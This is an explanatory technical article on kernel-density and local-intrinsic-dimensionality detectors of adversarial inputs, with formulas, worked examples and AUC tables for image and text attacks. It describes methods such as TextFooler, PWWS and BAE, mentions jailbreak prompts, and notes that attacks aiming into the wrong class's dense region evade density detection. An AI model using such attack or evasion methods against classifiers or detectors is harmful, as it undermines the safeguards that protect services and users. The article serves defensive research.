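# Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality as detectors of adversarial text: which assumptions hold for language-model features

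## Adversarial inputs, language-model features and the idea of detecting attacks by density

Researchers use two statistical measures, kernel density estimation (KDE) and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), to detect adversarial inputs to neural networks. An adversarial input is one that somebody alters or writes to make a model err or break its rules. Both measures compare the numbers that a network computes internally for an input with those for a reference set of normal examples. KDE estimates how common such an input is. LID measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from the input, a rate that behaves like a dimension. An input counts as suspicious if it lies where normal examples are sparse, or if its neighbours seem to fill too many dimensions.

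Researchers developed the two detectors for image classifiers in 2017 and 2018, and others later applied them to text. Both depend on the geometry of a network's internal features, and a language model may not arrange texts the way an image classifier arranges pictures.

### Attacks on images and on text

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the classic image attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For every pixel value in a photograph, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and then moved the value by 0.007 in that direction, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The picture looks unchanged to a person, but the network's classification changes from "panda" to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). Goodfellow and colleagues attributed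 the effect to many small changes adding up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ can shift the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ although no single input moves by more than $\epsilon$.

An attacker cannot make such an invisible change to text, because they have to alter whole characters or words, but the change can still be slight. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) took a news item headed "seoul allies calm on nuclear shock", which a classifier had labelled as science and technology with 74% confidence. When they replaced "nuclear" with "atomic", the classifier labelled it as world news with 87% confidence.

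Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, give a formal definition. Let $F$ be the model and $F^*$ an oracle that always knows the right label. An altered text $x_{adv}$ is a successful adversarial example of $x$ if

$$F^*(x) = F(x) \neq F(x_{adv})$$

and if the pair also passes a list of similarity checks, for instance that a separate sentence encoder rates the two texts as close in meaning. The definition does not require that the oracle give $x_{adv}$ the same label as $x$. It leaves that to the similarity checks, which are themselves software and can be wrong.

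Character edits, one of a handful of attacks that recur in the literature, swap, drop or add letters, or imitate typing slips. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) found that one or two such edits cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used 2018 language model, from 89% to 31% at recognising paraphrases.

Word substitution is the most studied family, and three versions of it matter here:

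- TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, deletes each word in turn to find out which ones the classifier relies on, then replaces those with near-synonyms until the label flips.
- PWWS, the method of Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and starts with the words where a swap does the most damage, weighted by how much the prediction depends on the word.
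- BAE, which Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, introduced, hides a word, or opens a gap beside one, and lets BERT propose something that fits the context.

All three are effective even though they need only the classifier's output probabilities. On Yelp restaurant reviews, Jin and colleagues reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 97.0% to 6.6% by changing 13.9% of the words.

Back-translation rephrases the whole sentence. The attacker translates it into another language and back, and keeps a version that means the same but changes the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, did this through Portuguese and French and derived general rules from the results. One rule, replacing "movie" with "film", changed 2% of a sentiment classifier's correct predictions.

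A jailbreak prompt is text that a user writes to make a chat model do what its safety rules forbid, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in a story. It fits the formal definition of an adversarial input poorly, because there is often no harmless original that it modifies and no correct label to flip.

Studies disagree on how well word-level attacks preserve meaning. Jin and colleagues found that human judges gave film reviews altered by their TextFooler attack the same label as the originals in 92% of cases. Garg and Ramakrishnan found, on three datasets, that annotators recognised the intended sentiment of 90% to 96% of original texts, but only 79% to 83% of those altered by TextFooler and 84% to 85% of those altered by their own attack, BAE. So some of the "adversarial" examples in any benchmark are texts whose meaning has changed or become unclear, and a detector that catches them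 may be reacting to clumsy English.

### How a transformer turns text into a feature vector

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. A transformer, the architecture behind BERT and today's chat models, passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds a weighted mixture of other tokens' lists to each token's list, so the numbers for "shock" in the Seoul headline come to reflect that the shock is nuclear.

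The result is a block of numbers, which *Pooling And Attention* (2024) writes as layers × tokens × size. BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, has 12 layers and produces 768 numbers per token in each layer, so a review of 25 tokens produces 12 × 25 × 768 = 230,400 numbers. Longer reviews produce more, but a detector needs a list of the same length for every input, called the feature vector. The designer must choose which layer to take it from and how to combine the token vectors into one, which is called pooling.

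For BERT, the usual choice is the last-layer vector of the first token, a special marker placed before every text. Classifiers built on BERT make their predictions from this vector. This works because BERT's attention runs in both directions, so the marker's vector can include information from the entire text. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites experiments in which other tokens and intermediate layers held useful information that this vector had lost.

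Chat models are mostly decoder-only transformers, in which a token can draw only on the tokens before it. The first token is therefore useless as a summary of the text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) treats the last token's vector as a summary because that token can draw on the whole text. This works less well for long texts. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) derives a bound on how strongly an early token can influence the last token's vector. The bound depends on a single attention weight, which can shrink quickly as layers accumulate. In tests of sentence similarity, the quality of last-token vectors fell sharply as the inputs grew longer.

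Averaging over all tokens avoids that bottleneck but dilutes any signal that sits in a few tokens. This is a problem for attack detection, because a one-word swap in a 200-word review is such a signal, even if attention spreads part of its effect to the neighbouring words. A fourth option is to take the largest value of each coordinate across tokens, which keeps rare signals but is more sensitive to outliers. No method is best in every case. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* scored companies' texts on environmental, social and governance themes, and found that the last token did best on the environmental theme and the maximum did best on the other two. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 pooling strategies for decoder-only models. A detection result thus holds for a particular layer and pooling method, and may not carry over to another vector from the same model.

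BERT-base's feature vectors have 768 coordinates, which is at the low end for language models. *Understanding LLM Embeddings for Regression* (2024) lists 4,096 for the largest model in Google's T5 family and 1,536 to 14,336 for the Gemini models of that time. The number of coordinates is the ambient dimension. The intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data vary, may be far smaller.

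It also matters whether the model has been trained on the task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways of using a pretrained model. In fine-tuning, a developer adds a small classification layer and trains all the parameters together on labelled examples, which yields fine-tuned features. In the other approach, the developer leaves the model unchanged and extracts its vectors, here called frozen features. In identifying names in text, frozen features came within 0.3 points of fine-tuning on the F1 accuracy score.

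That result is only limited evidence that frozen features suit a density detector, because Devlin and colleagues trained a further network on top of them, and training can find the directions that matter among hundreds that do not. A basic density detector has no such training stage and counts every coordinate equally when it measures distance. Frozen features also come with no classes. Fine-tuning helps because it sorts texts by class, which lets a detector compare a new input with reference examples of the class that the model predicts.

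### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector turns each feature vector into a score and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. KDE treats low density as suspicious, while LID treats high values as suspicious. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Moving the threshold to raise the true positive rate also raises the false positive rate. Yoo and colleagues, for example, set the threshold so that the detector flags 10% of normal texts.

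Whether a 10% false-positive rate is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives 10,000 normal messages and 10 attacks, and the detector catches 9 of the attacks. It also flags 1,000 normal messages, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged messages is an attack.

Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by using the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random normal one. If three attacks score 5, 4 and 2 and three normal texts score 3, 1 and 1, the attack has the higher score in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

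The AUC is the same whether attacks make up half of the traffic or a thousandth of it, and two detectors with equal AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at the low false positive rates that a real service needs. Most experiments also count only successful attacks as adversarial and discard the attempts that failed to fool the model, though someone running a real system would want to catch those too.

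Detectors also differ in whether they need examples of attacks. Some are trained on them. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), who introduced the density detector in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, objected that such examples cover only an unknown fraction of possible attacks, so a modified attack may go undetected. Of the six text detectors that Yoo and colleagues list, four need attack examples for training and a fifth needs them for tuning. Only their own, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of normal texts, needs none.

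Density and LID scores need only normal data, but the full detector often also needs attacked examples for training. Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, compute one LID value for each of BERT's 12 layers and train a classifier on these values, using both normal and attacked texts. Feinman and colleagues likewise used a trained classifier to combine density with a second score. Good results from such classifiers are weaker evidence about the geometry, because a classifier can use any consistent difference between normal and attacked examples, including the opposite of what the theory predicts.

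### The argument for density and its five assumptions

The theory assumes that normal data lie near a manifold, a smooth, low-dimensional surface inside the much larger feature space. Feinman and colleagues reasoned that moving an input along this surface changes its true label, for example from a 3 to an 8. An attack changes the model's answer but not the true label, so it must push the input off the surface, into a region where normal data are rare.

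The assumption that adversarial inputs lie in low-density regions is plausible for images, since no camera produces the pixel pattern that an attacker computes. It is much less obvious for text, because a synonym swap may turn one normal sentence into another. For example, an editor could have written the altered headline "Seoul allies calm on atomic shock".

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if two images look identical to a person but fall into different classes inside the network, distance between network features is a flawed measure of similarity. A density detector uses that distance to find an input's neighbours, but it also relies on the flaw, because it can catch an attack only if a tiny change to the input moves the features a long way.

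The case for both detectors comes down to five assumptions:

- The manifold assumption is that normal features lie near surfaces of low and fairly stable dimension. If the dimension varies widely from one normal text to the next, a high LID is no sign of an attack.
- The departure assumption is that an attack moves features away from those surfaces, to lower density or higher LID. If the attacked text lands among normal examples of the wrong class instead, its score looks ordinary and the detector misses it.
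- The distance assumption is that features that are close together come from inputs that are alike in ways that matter. If closeness mostly reflects text length or a few oversized coordinates, the detector compares an input with the wrong neighbours.
- The sample assumption is that the reference set is large enough for the estimate to be accurate. If it is too small, gaps in the sample pass for gaps in the language, and harmless texts that fall into them set off alarms.
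- The reference assumption is that the reference set represents the normal inputs the system will meet in use. If it holds only film reviews, an honest review of a toaster may look like an attack.

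## How the kernel density detector works

The density detector measures how close a new input lies to the training examples of the class that the network has just assigned to it. Feinman and colleagues compute this in four steps:

1. Run every training image through the trained network and store its feature vector from the last hidden layer, sorted by class.
2. Run the new image through the network and record its feature vector and its predicted class.
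3. Place a bell-shaped bump, called a Gaussian kernel, on each stored vector of the predicted class, and average the heights of all these bumps at the position of the new vector.
4. Flag the image if the result is below a threshold.

Step 3 compares the input's features only with those of the predicted class. Suppose an attack makes the network classify an image of a 3 as an 8. The image's features may still lie close to those of many ordinary 3s, so a density estimate over all the digits could look normal. The same features are more likely to look out of place when compared only with those of 8s.

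As a formula, the score of an input $x$ with predicted class $t$ is

$$\hat K(x, X_t) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $X_t$ is the set of training examples with label $t$, $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector of $x$, and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth, which sets the width of the bumps. A training example adds 1 to the sum if it coincides with the new vector, 0.37 if it lies one bandwidth away, and only 0.02 at two bandwidths.

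Feinman and colleagues chose the last hidden layer because they expected each class to form a flatter, simpler surface there than in the raw pixels. The layer is also small, with 128 units in the two networks that classify digits and 512 in the one that classifies photographs in their published code, *detecting adversarial samples*.

Using hidden features has a theoretical drawback. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, points out that they depend on arbitrary choices, such as the scale of a unit, that don't affect what the network computes. Many networks use units that turn negative values into zero and pass positive ones on. Multiplying such a unit's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But the unit then counts 100 times as much in every squared distance, so the density scores change. In practice, hidden features still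 do well. Armenta compared them with a representation that such rescaling doesn't affect, using six detectors and 16 attacks on one image classifier, and the last hidden layer gave better results with five of the six detectors.

### Choosing the bandwidth

An example in the plane shows how much the density estimate depends on $\sigma$. A class has three training points, (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The test point (0.5,0.5) lies among them, at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. The test point (3,3) lies outside, at squared distances of 18, 13 and 13.

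With a bandwidth of 1, the inner point scores $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$ and the outer one scores $(e^{-18} + 2e^{-13})/3 \approx 0.0000015$. A threshold of 0.01 correctly accepts the inner point and flags the outer one.

With a bandwidth of 0.1, the formula divides every squared distance by 0.01, and the inner point's score drops to $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. The outer point scores about $10^{-565}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. This is one reason to work with the logarithm of the density. The inner point still correctly scores higher than the outer one, but a new point exactly at (0,0) would score 0.33, so the inner point now looks extremely isolated too. Any sensible threshold flags both. Feinman and colleagues call such an estimate "spiky" because it has a peak at every training example and gaps in between. As the bandwidth approaches zero, only the nearest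 training example matters.

A bandwidth that is too large blurs the picture instead. At $\sigma = 10$ the two test points score 0.995 and 0.86, although one is typical of the class and the other is not. When $\sigma$ is much larger than all the distances, the exponential is almost a straight line, and the score becomes

$$\hat K \approx 1 - \frac{\|\phi(x)-\mu\|^2 + v}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the class and $v$ is the average squared distance of its members from that mean. The detector then ranks inputs only by their distance from the class mean, and all information about the shape of the class is gone. If the training examples formed a ring, the empty centre would get the highest score.

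The standard way to choose between these extremes is to pick the bandwidth that makes the training data most probable. Each point has to be left out when its own density is computed, because otherwise it sits on top of its own bump and the narrowest bandwidth always wins. To compare bandwidths fairly, one also divides each bump by its volume, which is $\pi\sigma^2$ in the plane. For the three training points, a bandwidth of 1 is the best of the three candidates:

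| Bandwidth | Score at (0.5,0.5) | Score at (3,3) | Log-likelihood of left-out points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2 \times 10^{-22}$ | about $10^{-565}$ | −291 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.0000015 | −7.2 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.86 | −17.3 |

With more training data, the gaps between examples shrink, so the bandwidth can be smaller. Three points are enough for an illustration in two dimensions, but getting enough examples in hundreds of dimensions is a serious problem.

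The best bandwidth for real features varies considerably. Feinman and colleagues used cross-validation to choose 1.20 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.26 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and 1.00 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and they warn users in their code to tune it again for any other network. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tuned the bandwidth for their own networks and chose 3.79, 0.26 and 1.0, the values that gave the best average AUC across several attacks. This criterion favours the detector, and only someone who already has attacked examples can use it.

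### Where an adversarial point may lie

Even if the departure assumption holds, as Feinman and colleagues suppose, an attacked image can lie in three different positions:

- **Far from the surface of the wrong class.** The density is low, and the detector catches the attack.
- **Near that surface but far from the decision boundary**, the border at which the network switches from one class to the other. Feinman and colleagues picture the attacked image in a "pocket", a dent in the wrong class's surface. The density is high and the network has little reason to be unsure of its answer, so the attack is very hard to detect.
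- **Near that surface and near the decision boundary.** Density is again a poor guide, but a small disturbance to the network could change its answer.

They added a second score, dropout uncertainty, to cover situations that density misses, and it suits points near the boundary best. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. If one leaves it on after training and runs the same image $T$ times, the network gives $T$ slightly different outputs $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T$. Their variance is the uncertainty:

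$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat y_i^{\top}\hat y_i - \bar y^{\top}\bar y$$

where $\bar y$ is the average output. With two classes, if every run gives (1,0), the uncertainty is 0. If half the runs give (1,0) and the other half (0,1), it is 0.5. Feinman and colleagues used 50 runs per image. Their justification comes from earlier work that showed dropout to approximate a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error bar to each prediction. In such a model, two points equally far from their nearest training example can have very different error bars, so uncertainty can add something that distance does not provide.

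Another limitation of kernel density is that it reduces all the distances to one number, so different patterns of distances can produce the same score. Ma and colleagues constructed a normal point and an adversarial point that each had 50 nearby neighbours at the same average distance. Both points had a kernel density of 0.92, even though the number of neighbours grew with distance at very different rates.

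### Results by attack

The experiments of Feinman and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with networks that classified 98.7%, 82.6% and 92.2% of normal test images correctly. They attacked only images that the network had got right, in five ways:

- FGSM is the single-step attack behind the panda that became a gibbon.
- BIM-A repeats a smaller version of that step and stops as soon as the label flips.
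- BIM-B takes the same steps but continues for a fixed number of rounds, well past the flip.
- JSMA repeatedly alters the pair of pixels that does most to raise a chosen wrong class.
- C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches by optimisation for a small change that produces the wrong label.

For each attacked image, they also made a noisy one, with random changes of the same size, and counted it as normal. This makes the test harder and more informative, because a detector that reacts to any change in the pixels would flag the noisy images too. Random noise lowered the classifiers' accuracy far less than the attacks did. Accuracy was 97.2% on noisy MNIST images and 79.2% on noisy images from the other two datasets, but at most 7.1% under any attack.

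The attacks usually lowered the density. On MNIST, between 90% and 99% of attacked images had a lower density than their originals, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-10 the share was 99% for BIM-B and above 91% for JSMA and C&W, but only 76% for BIM-A and 70% for FGSM. These figures overstate how well the detector can separate attacked images from unattacked ones, because it never has the original image and must compare each score with those of other images.

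The AUC is a fairer measure. Feinman and colleagues published it by attack only for the combined detector, a logistic regression that they trained on the density and uncertainty of normal, noisy and attacked images. Ma and colleagues reused their framework and also measured density alone, with newly trained networks and an optimisation attack of the C&W type. The first three columns of figures below are for the combined detector of Feinman and colleagues, and the last three are for density alone:

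| Attack | Both scores, MNIST | Both, CIFAR-10 | Both, SVHN | Density alone, MNIST | Density, CIFAR-10 | Density, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| BIM-A | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| BIM-B | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| JSMA | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| C&W | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

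Density alone therefore detects some attacks much better than others, even with a bandwidth tuned on attacks. It is nearly perfect against BIM-B but not far above guessing against FGSM on CIFAR-10. Adding uncertainty narrowed this gap in experiments by Ma and colleagues, raising the AUC from 0.69 to 0.90 for JSMA on MNIST and from 0.70 to 0.87 for FGSM on SVHN.

The BIM-A attack stops just past the decision boundary, so density can detect it only if the space between classes is fairly empty. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, the density AUC fell with the network's accuracy, from 0.98 on MNIST (99% accurate) to 0.77 on SVHN (92%) and 0.68 on CIFAR-10 (85%). Three datasets are weak evidence, but this is the pattern we would expect if less accurate networks leave less empty space between classes.

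A trained detector can work well on BIM-B even though the assumption behind it fails. Attacked images are supposed to make the network less certain, yet on CIFAR-10 only 4% of BIM-B images had a higher uncertainty than their originals. The attack had pushed them so far into the wrong class that the network was more certain than before. A detector that Ma and colleagues trained on the uncertainty of BIM-B images still reached an AUC of 0.97, because it could learn that unusually low uncertainty meant an attack. When they trained it instead on FGSM images, where high uncertainty indicates an attack, its AUC on BIM-B was 0.03, which means its ranking was almost completely reversed.

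### Density along the path of an attack

Feinman and colleagues checked their reasoning by tracking a few MNIST images through the rounds of BIM. After each round they computed the image's density among examples of its true class and among examples of the class it was finally assigned. Density in the true class fell while density in the final class rose, and the two usually crossed near the round in which the predicted label changed. They concluded that the attack moves the image out of its true class and towards the wrong one, but not quite into it.

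Along this path, the detector's score falls until the label flips, because it is the density in the true class. After the flip, it is the density in the wrong class, so it rises as the attack continues. This makes attacks that continue past the flip harder to detect. The MNIST figures are consistent with this, since 2% of BIM-A images had a density at least as high as their originals, compared with 9.5% of BIM-B images, which had moved further.

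On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the attack that went further was much easier to detect, probably because it overshot the wrong class. In a one-dimensional example, the true class is centred at 0 and the wrong class at 10, and the network's confidence in the wrong class grows with the difference between the squared distances to the two centres, $x^2 - (x-10)^2 = 20x - 100$. The label flips at 5 and the density of the wrong class peaks at 10, but confidence keeps rising beyond that. An attack that maximises only confidence therefore passes through the dense region and out the other side. At 20 it is as far from the centre of the wrong class as it was at the start. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) describes this effect in a classifier that represents each class by a centre in feature space. Attacks optimised to reach very high confidence ended far outside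 the normal data, and detection was almost perfect. Feinman and colleagues used a different type of network, so this explanation remains a conjecture for their results.

How far an attack moves a model's outputs past the decision boundary depends largely on the attack's design. Armenta measured how much six attacks changed the outputs of six image classifiers. Attacks that stop once the label changes, including C&W, barely moved the outputs past the boundary. Attacks that use up a fixed budget moved them well beyond it, and FGSM fell in between. This order was nearly the same in every classifier. Among text attacks, TextFooler stops once the label changes, which makes it more like BIM-A than BIM-B, although replacing a word is a coarser change than slightly adjusting pixels.

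The detector therefore works only if attacks stop short of the wrong class's dense region or run past it. An attack that ends inside that region scores like a normal input. The method doesn't prevent an attacker from aiming there, and Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that later work on image models defeated the detector with attacks that took its score into account.

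## How the local intrinsic dimensionality detector works

Ma and colleagues use local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to detect adversarial images because it measures how fast the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance, which kernel density can miss.

### Dimension as a rate of growth

If we double the radius of a neighbourhood, a stretch of line becomes twice as long, a disc four times as large and a ball eight times as large. In $m$ dimensions, volume is proportional to $r^m$, so the dimension follows from the volumes $V_1$ and $V_2$ of two balls with radii $r_1$ and $r_2$:

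$$m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

For the disc this gives $\ln 4/\ln 2 = 2$. With data, one counts points instead of measuring volume. Chelly, Houle and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, illustrate this with three sets of points in the plane. In each set, about 120 points lie inside a circle, whose radius is then increased by a factor of 1.4. The larger circle should hold 168 points if the dimension is 1, 235 if it is 2, and 461 if it is 4. One of the sets has an LID of 4, although its points lie in a plane. LID depends only on distances from the central point, and in this set the number of points within a given distance grows with the fourth power of that distance.

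For the formal definition, let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random normal example lies within distance $r$ of the point $x$. The LID at distance $r$ compares the growth in $F$ with a very small growth in the radius:

$$\mathrm{LID}(r) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\ln\big(F((1+\epsilon)r)/F(r)\big)}{\ln(1+\epsilon)} = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

The expression on the right is roughly the percentage by which the number of neighbours grows when the radius grows by one per cent. If $F(r) = c\,r^m$, then $F'(r) = c\,m\,r^{m-1}$ and the expression equals $m$ at every distance. With real data the expression changes with $r$, and the LID of $x$ is its limit as $r$ approaches zero. Where the data spread evenly over a surface, this limit is the dimension of the surface, but elsewhere it may not be a whole number.

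### Estimating LID from neighbour distances

Nobody knows $F$ for real features, so the LID has to come from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually small or large values. Under mild conditions, a distribution of distances looks like a power law close to zero, whatever its shape further out. Within a small radius $w$,

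$$F(r) \approx F(w)\left(\frac{r}{w}\right)^m$$

Dividing by $F(w)$ and differentiating gives the probability density of a neighbour's distance, provided that the neighbour lies within $w$. It is $\frac{m}{w}\left(\frac{r}{w}\right)^{m-1}$. The log-likelihood of all $k$ distances is therefore

$$\ell(m) = k \ln\frac{m}{w} + (m-1)\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{w}$$

The best estimate is the $m$ that makes the observed distances most probable. At this maximum the derivative, $k/m + \sum \ln(r_i/w)$, is zero. Solving for $m$, with the distance to the furthest neighbour, $r_k$, as the radius $w$, gives the maximum-likelihood estimator:

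$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln(r_k/r_i)}$$

This equals −1 divided by the average of $\ln(r_i/r_k)$.

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, had already derived almost the same formula differently. They imagined a ball of growing radius $r$ around $x$ and treated the neighbours it reaches as random arrivals, at a rate proportional to $m\,r^{m-1}$. Their version has $k-1$ in place of $k$ because the furthest neighbour always contributes zero to the sum. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) counts their method among the most influential intrinsic dimension estimators.

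Two examples with four neighbours show how the estimator behaves:

| Distances | Logarithms of $r_i/r_4$ | Average | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.386, −0.693, −0.288, 0 | −0.592 | 1.7 |
| 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0 | −0.163, −0.105, −0.051, 0 | −0.080 | 12.5 |

The estimate depends only on the ratios of the distances. If all four distances were ten times as large, the estimate would stay the same, but a kernel density with a fixed bandwidth would fall sharply.

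Nearly equal distances produce a high estimate even when the dimension is low. Suppose four examples lie on a straight line at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. A test point at position 0 has an estimated LID of 1.7. If we move it 10 units away from the line at a right angle, the distances become 10.05, 10.20, 10.44 and 10.77, and the estimate rises to 26, although all five points lie in a plane. The same effect occurs for any point well to one side of the data. In simulations with bell-shaped data, Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation within Tight Localities*, found that the estimates were notably too high for the outermost tenth of the points. Hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of many others, are another possible cause of nearly equal distances. If the distances are exactly equal, the average logarithm is zero and the estimate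 is undefined.

### Sampling error

Amsaleg and colleagues derived in 2015 that the variance of the estimate is $m^2/k$ for large $k$. The relative standard error is therefore about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 50% with 4 neighbours, 22% with 20 and 10% with 100. In their simulations, the estimates stabilized at around 100 distances.

The formula above also has two systematic errors. A calculation by Levina and Bickel implies that its estimates are too high on average by a factor of $k/(k-2)$, or about 11% with 20 neighbours. This does not harm detection, because it raises all scores in the same proportion.

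The second error works in the opposite direction, making estimates too low, and it grows with the dimension. For data that filled a flat 20-dimensional space, Amsaleg and colleagues obtained an average estimate of 12.4 from 1,000 points and 14.5 from 10,000. Levina and Bickel explain that the method needs many points inside a small ball, which takes a very large sample when the dimension is high. Because the error lowers high values most, it narrows the gap between normal points and points with a truly high dimension.

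LID also varies among normal data. Amsaleg and colleagues estimated the LID of 10,000 MNIST digits from raw pixels, using 1,000 neighbours for each, and found a mean of 6.3 and a standard deviation of 2.7. With so many neighbours, sampling error would be only about 3%, too small to explain this spread. An attack that raised the LID of a typical digit from 6 to 9 would leave it well within the normal range.

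### Why attacked images should have a high LID

LID can distinguish points that kernel density cannot. The two points that Ma and colleagues constructed have the same kernel density, but the normal point has an estimated LID of 1.53 and the adversarial point 4.36. Each point has 50 neighbours, which gives a relative error of about 14%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Their argument that real attacks behave like this starts from the manifold assumption, under which the LID of a normal image is the dimension of the surface it lies on. An MNIST image, for instance, has 784 pixels but an average LID of about 6. An attack can change every pixel, so it isn't confined to the few directions in which normal images vary. The attacked image is therefore very likely to end up slightly off the surface, in a region with far more dimensions.

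If most neighbours of the attacked image came from its original surface, the network would probably still classify it correctly. Ma and colleagues therefore expect the real neighbours used in the estimate to come from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

The argument depends mainly on this second step, because the first concerns the region that attacked images could occupy, while the detector measures distances only to normal examples. A point just off the surface has no normal examples within a very small radius, so $F(r)$ is zero at that scale and the theoretical LID doesn't exist. The argument therefore supports only a prediction about the pattern of distances at a larger scale. The example of the point beside a line supports the same prediction without requiring several surfaces.

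The detector also does not require that an attack change every coordinate. JSMA alters only selected pixels, and the detector still reaches an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96 against it. A change to a few pixels can alter many features deeper in the network. For the detector to work on text, a word substitution would similarly have to alter many features, even though it leaves most of the text unchanged.

### The detector step by step

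Ma and colleagues use LID values as inputs to a trained classifier:

1. Divide correctly classified normal images into random batches of 100.
2. Make an attacked copy of every image in a batch, and a noisy copy with random changes of the same size.
3. Run all 300 images through the network and record their features at every layer.
4. At each layer, measure the distance from each image to the normal images in its batch, and estimate its LID from the $k$ nearest.
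5. Train a logistic regression on the resulting lists of LID values, one value per layer, with attacked images as one class and normal and noisy images as the other.
6. For a new image, compute the same list of values against a batch of normal training images and let the logistic regression decide.

They chose the $k$ that gave the best average AUC across the attacks, which was 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN. The small batches save time because searching the whole training set for neighbours is slow. In steps 2 to 4, the reference batch contains the original of each attacked or noisy copy, but in a working system it would not.

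Unlike the density detector of Feinman and colleagues, this detector compares an image with normal images of all classes, whatever class the network predicts. It also combines values from many layers. The CIFAR-10 network provides 26 values per image because Ma and colleagues count the input and operations such as pooling as separate layers.

### Results against kernel density

LID had a higher AUC than density for every attack on every dataset:

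| Attack | Density, MNIST | LID, MNIST | Density, CIFAR-10 | LID, CIFAR-10 | Density, SVHN | LID, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| BIM-A | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| BIM-B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JSMA | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| C&W type | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The improvement was largest where density did worst, for example against FGSM on SVHN. LID also did better than density and dropout uncertainty combined in all 15 cases, though sometimes only slightly. Against BIM-A on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.83 for LID and 0.81 for the combination.

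Each detector in the table was trained and tested on the same kind of attack. When Ma and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 detectors only on FGSM, LID still reached 0.92 against BIM-B and 0.93 against the C&W-type attack. This is good evidence that different attacks change LID in a similar way. However, density reached 0.90 and 0.91 in the same test. LID's lead over density on the C&W-type attack shrank from 0.08 to 0.02, so much of that lead had depended on training with that attack.

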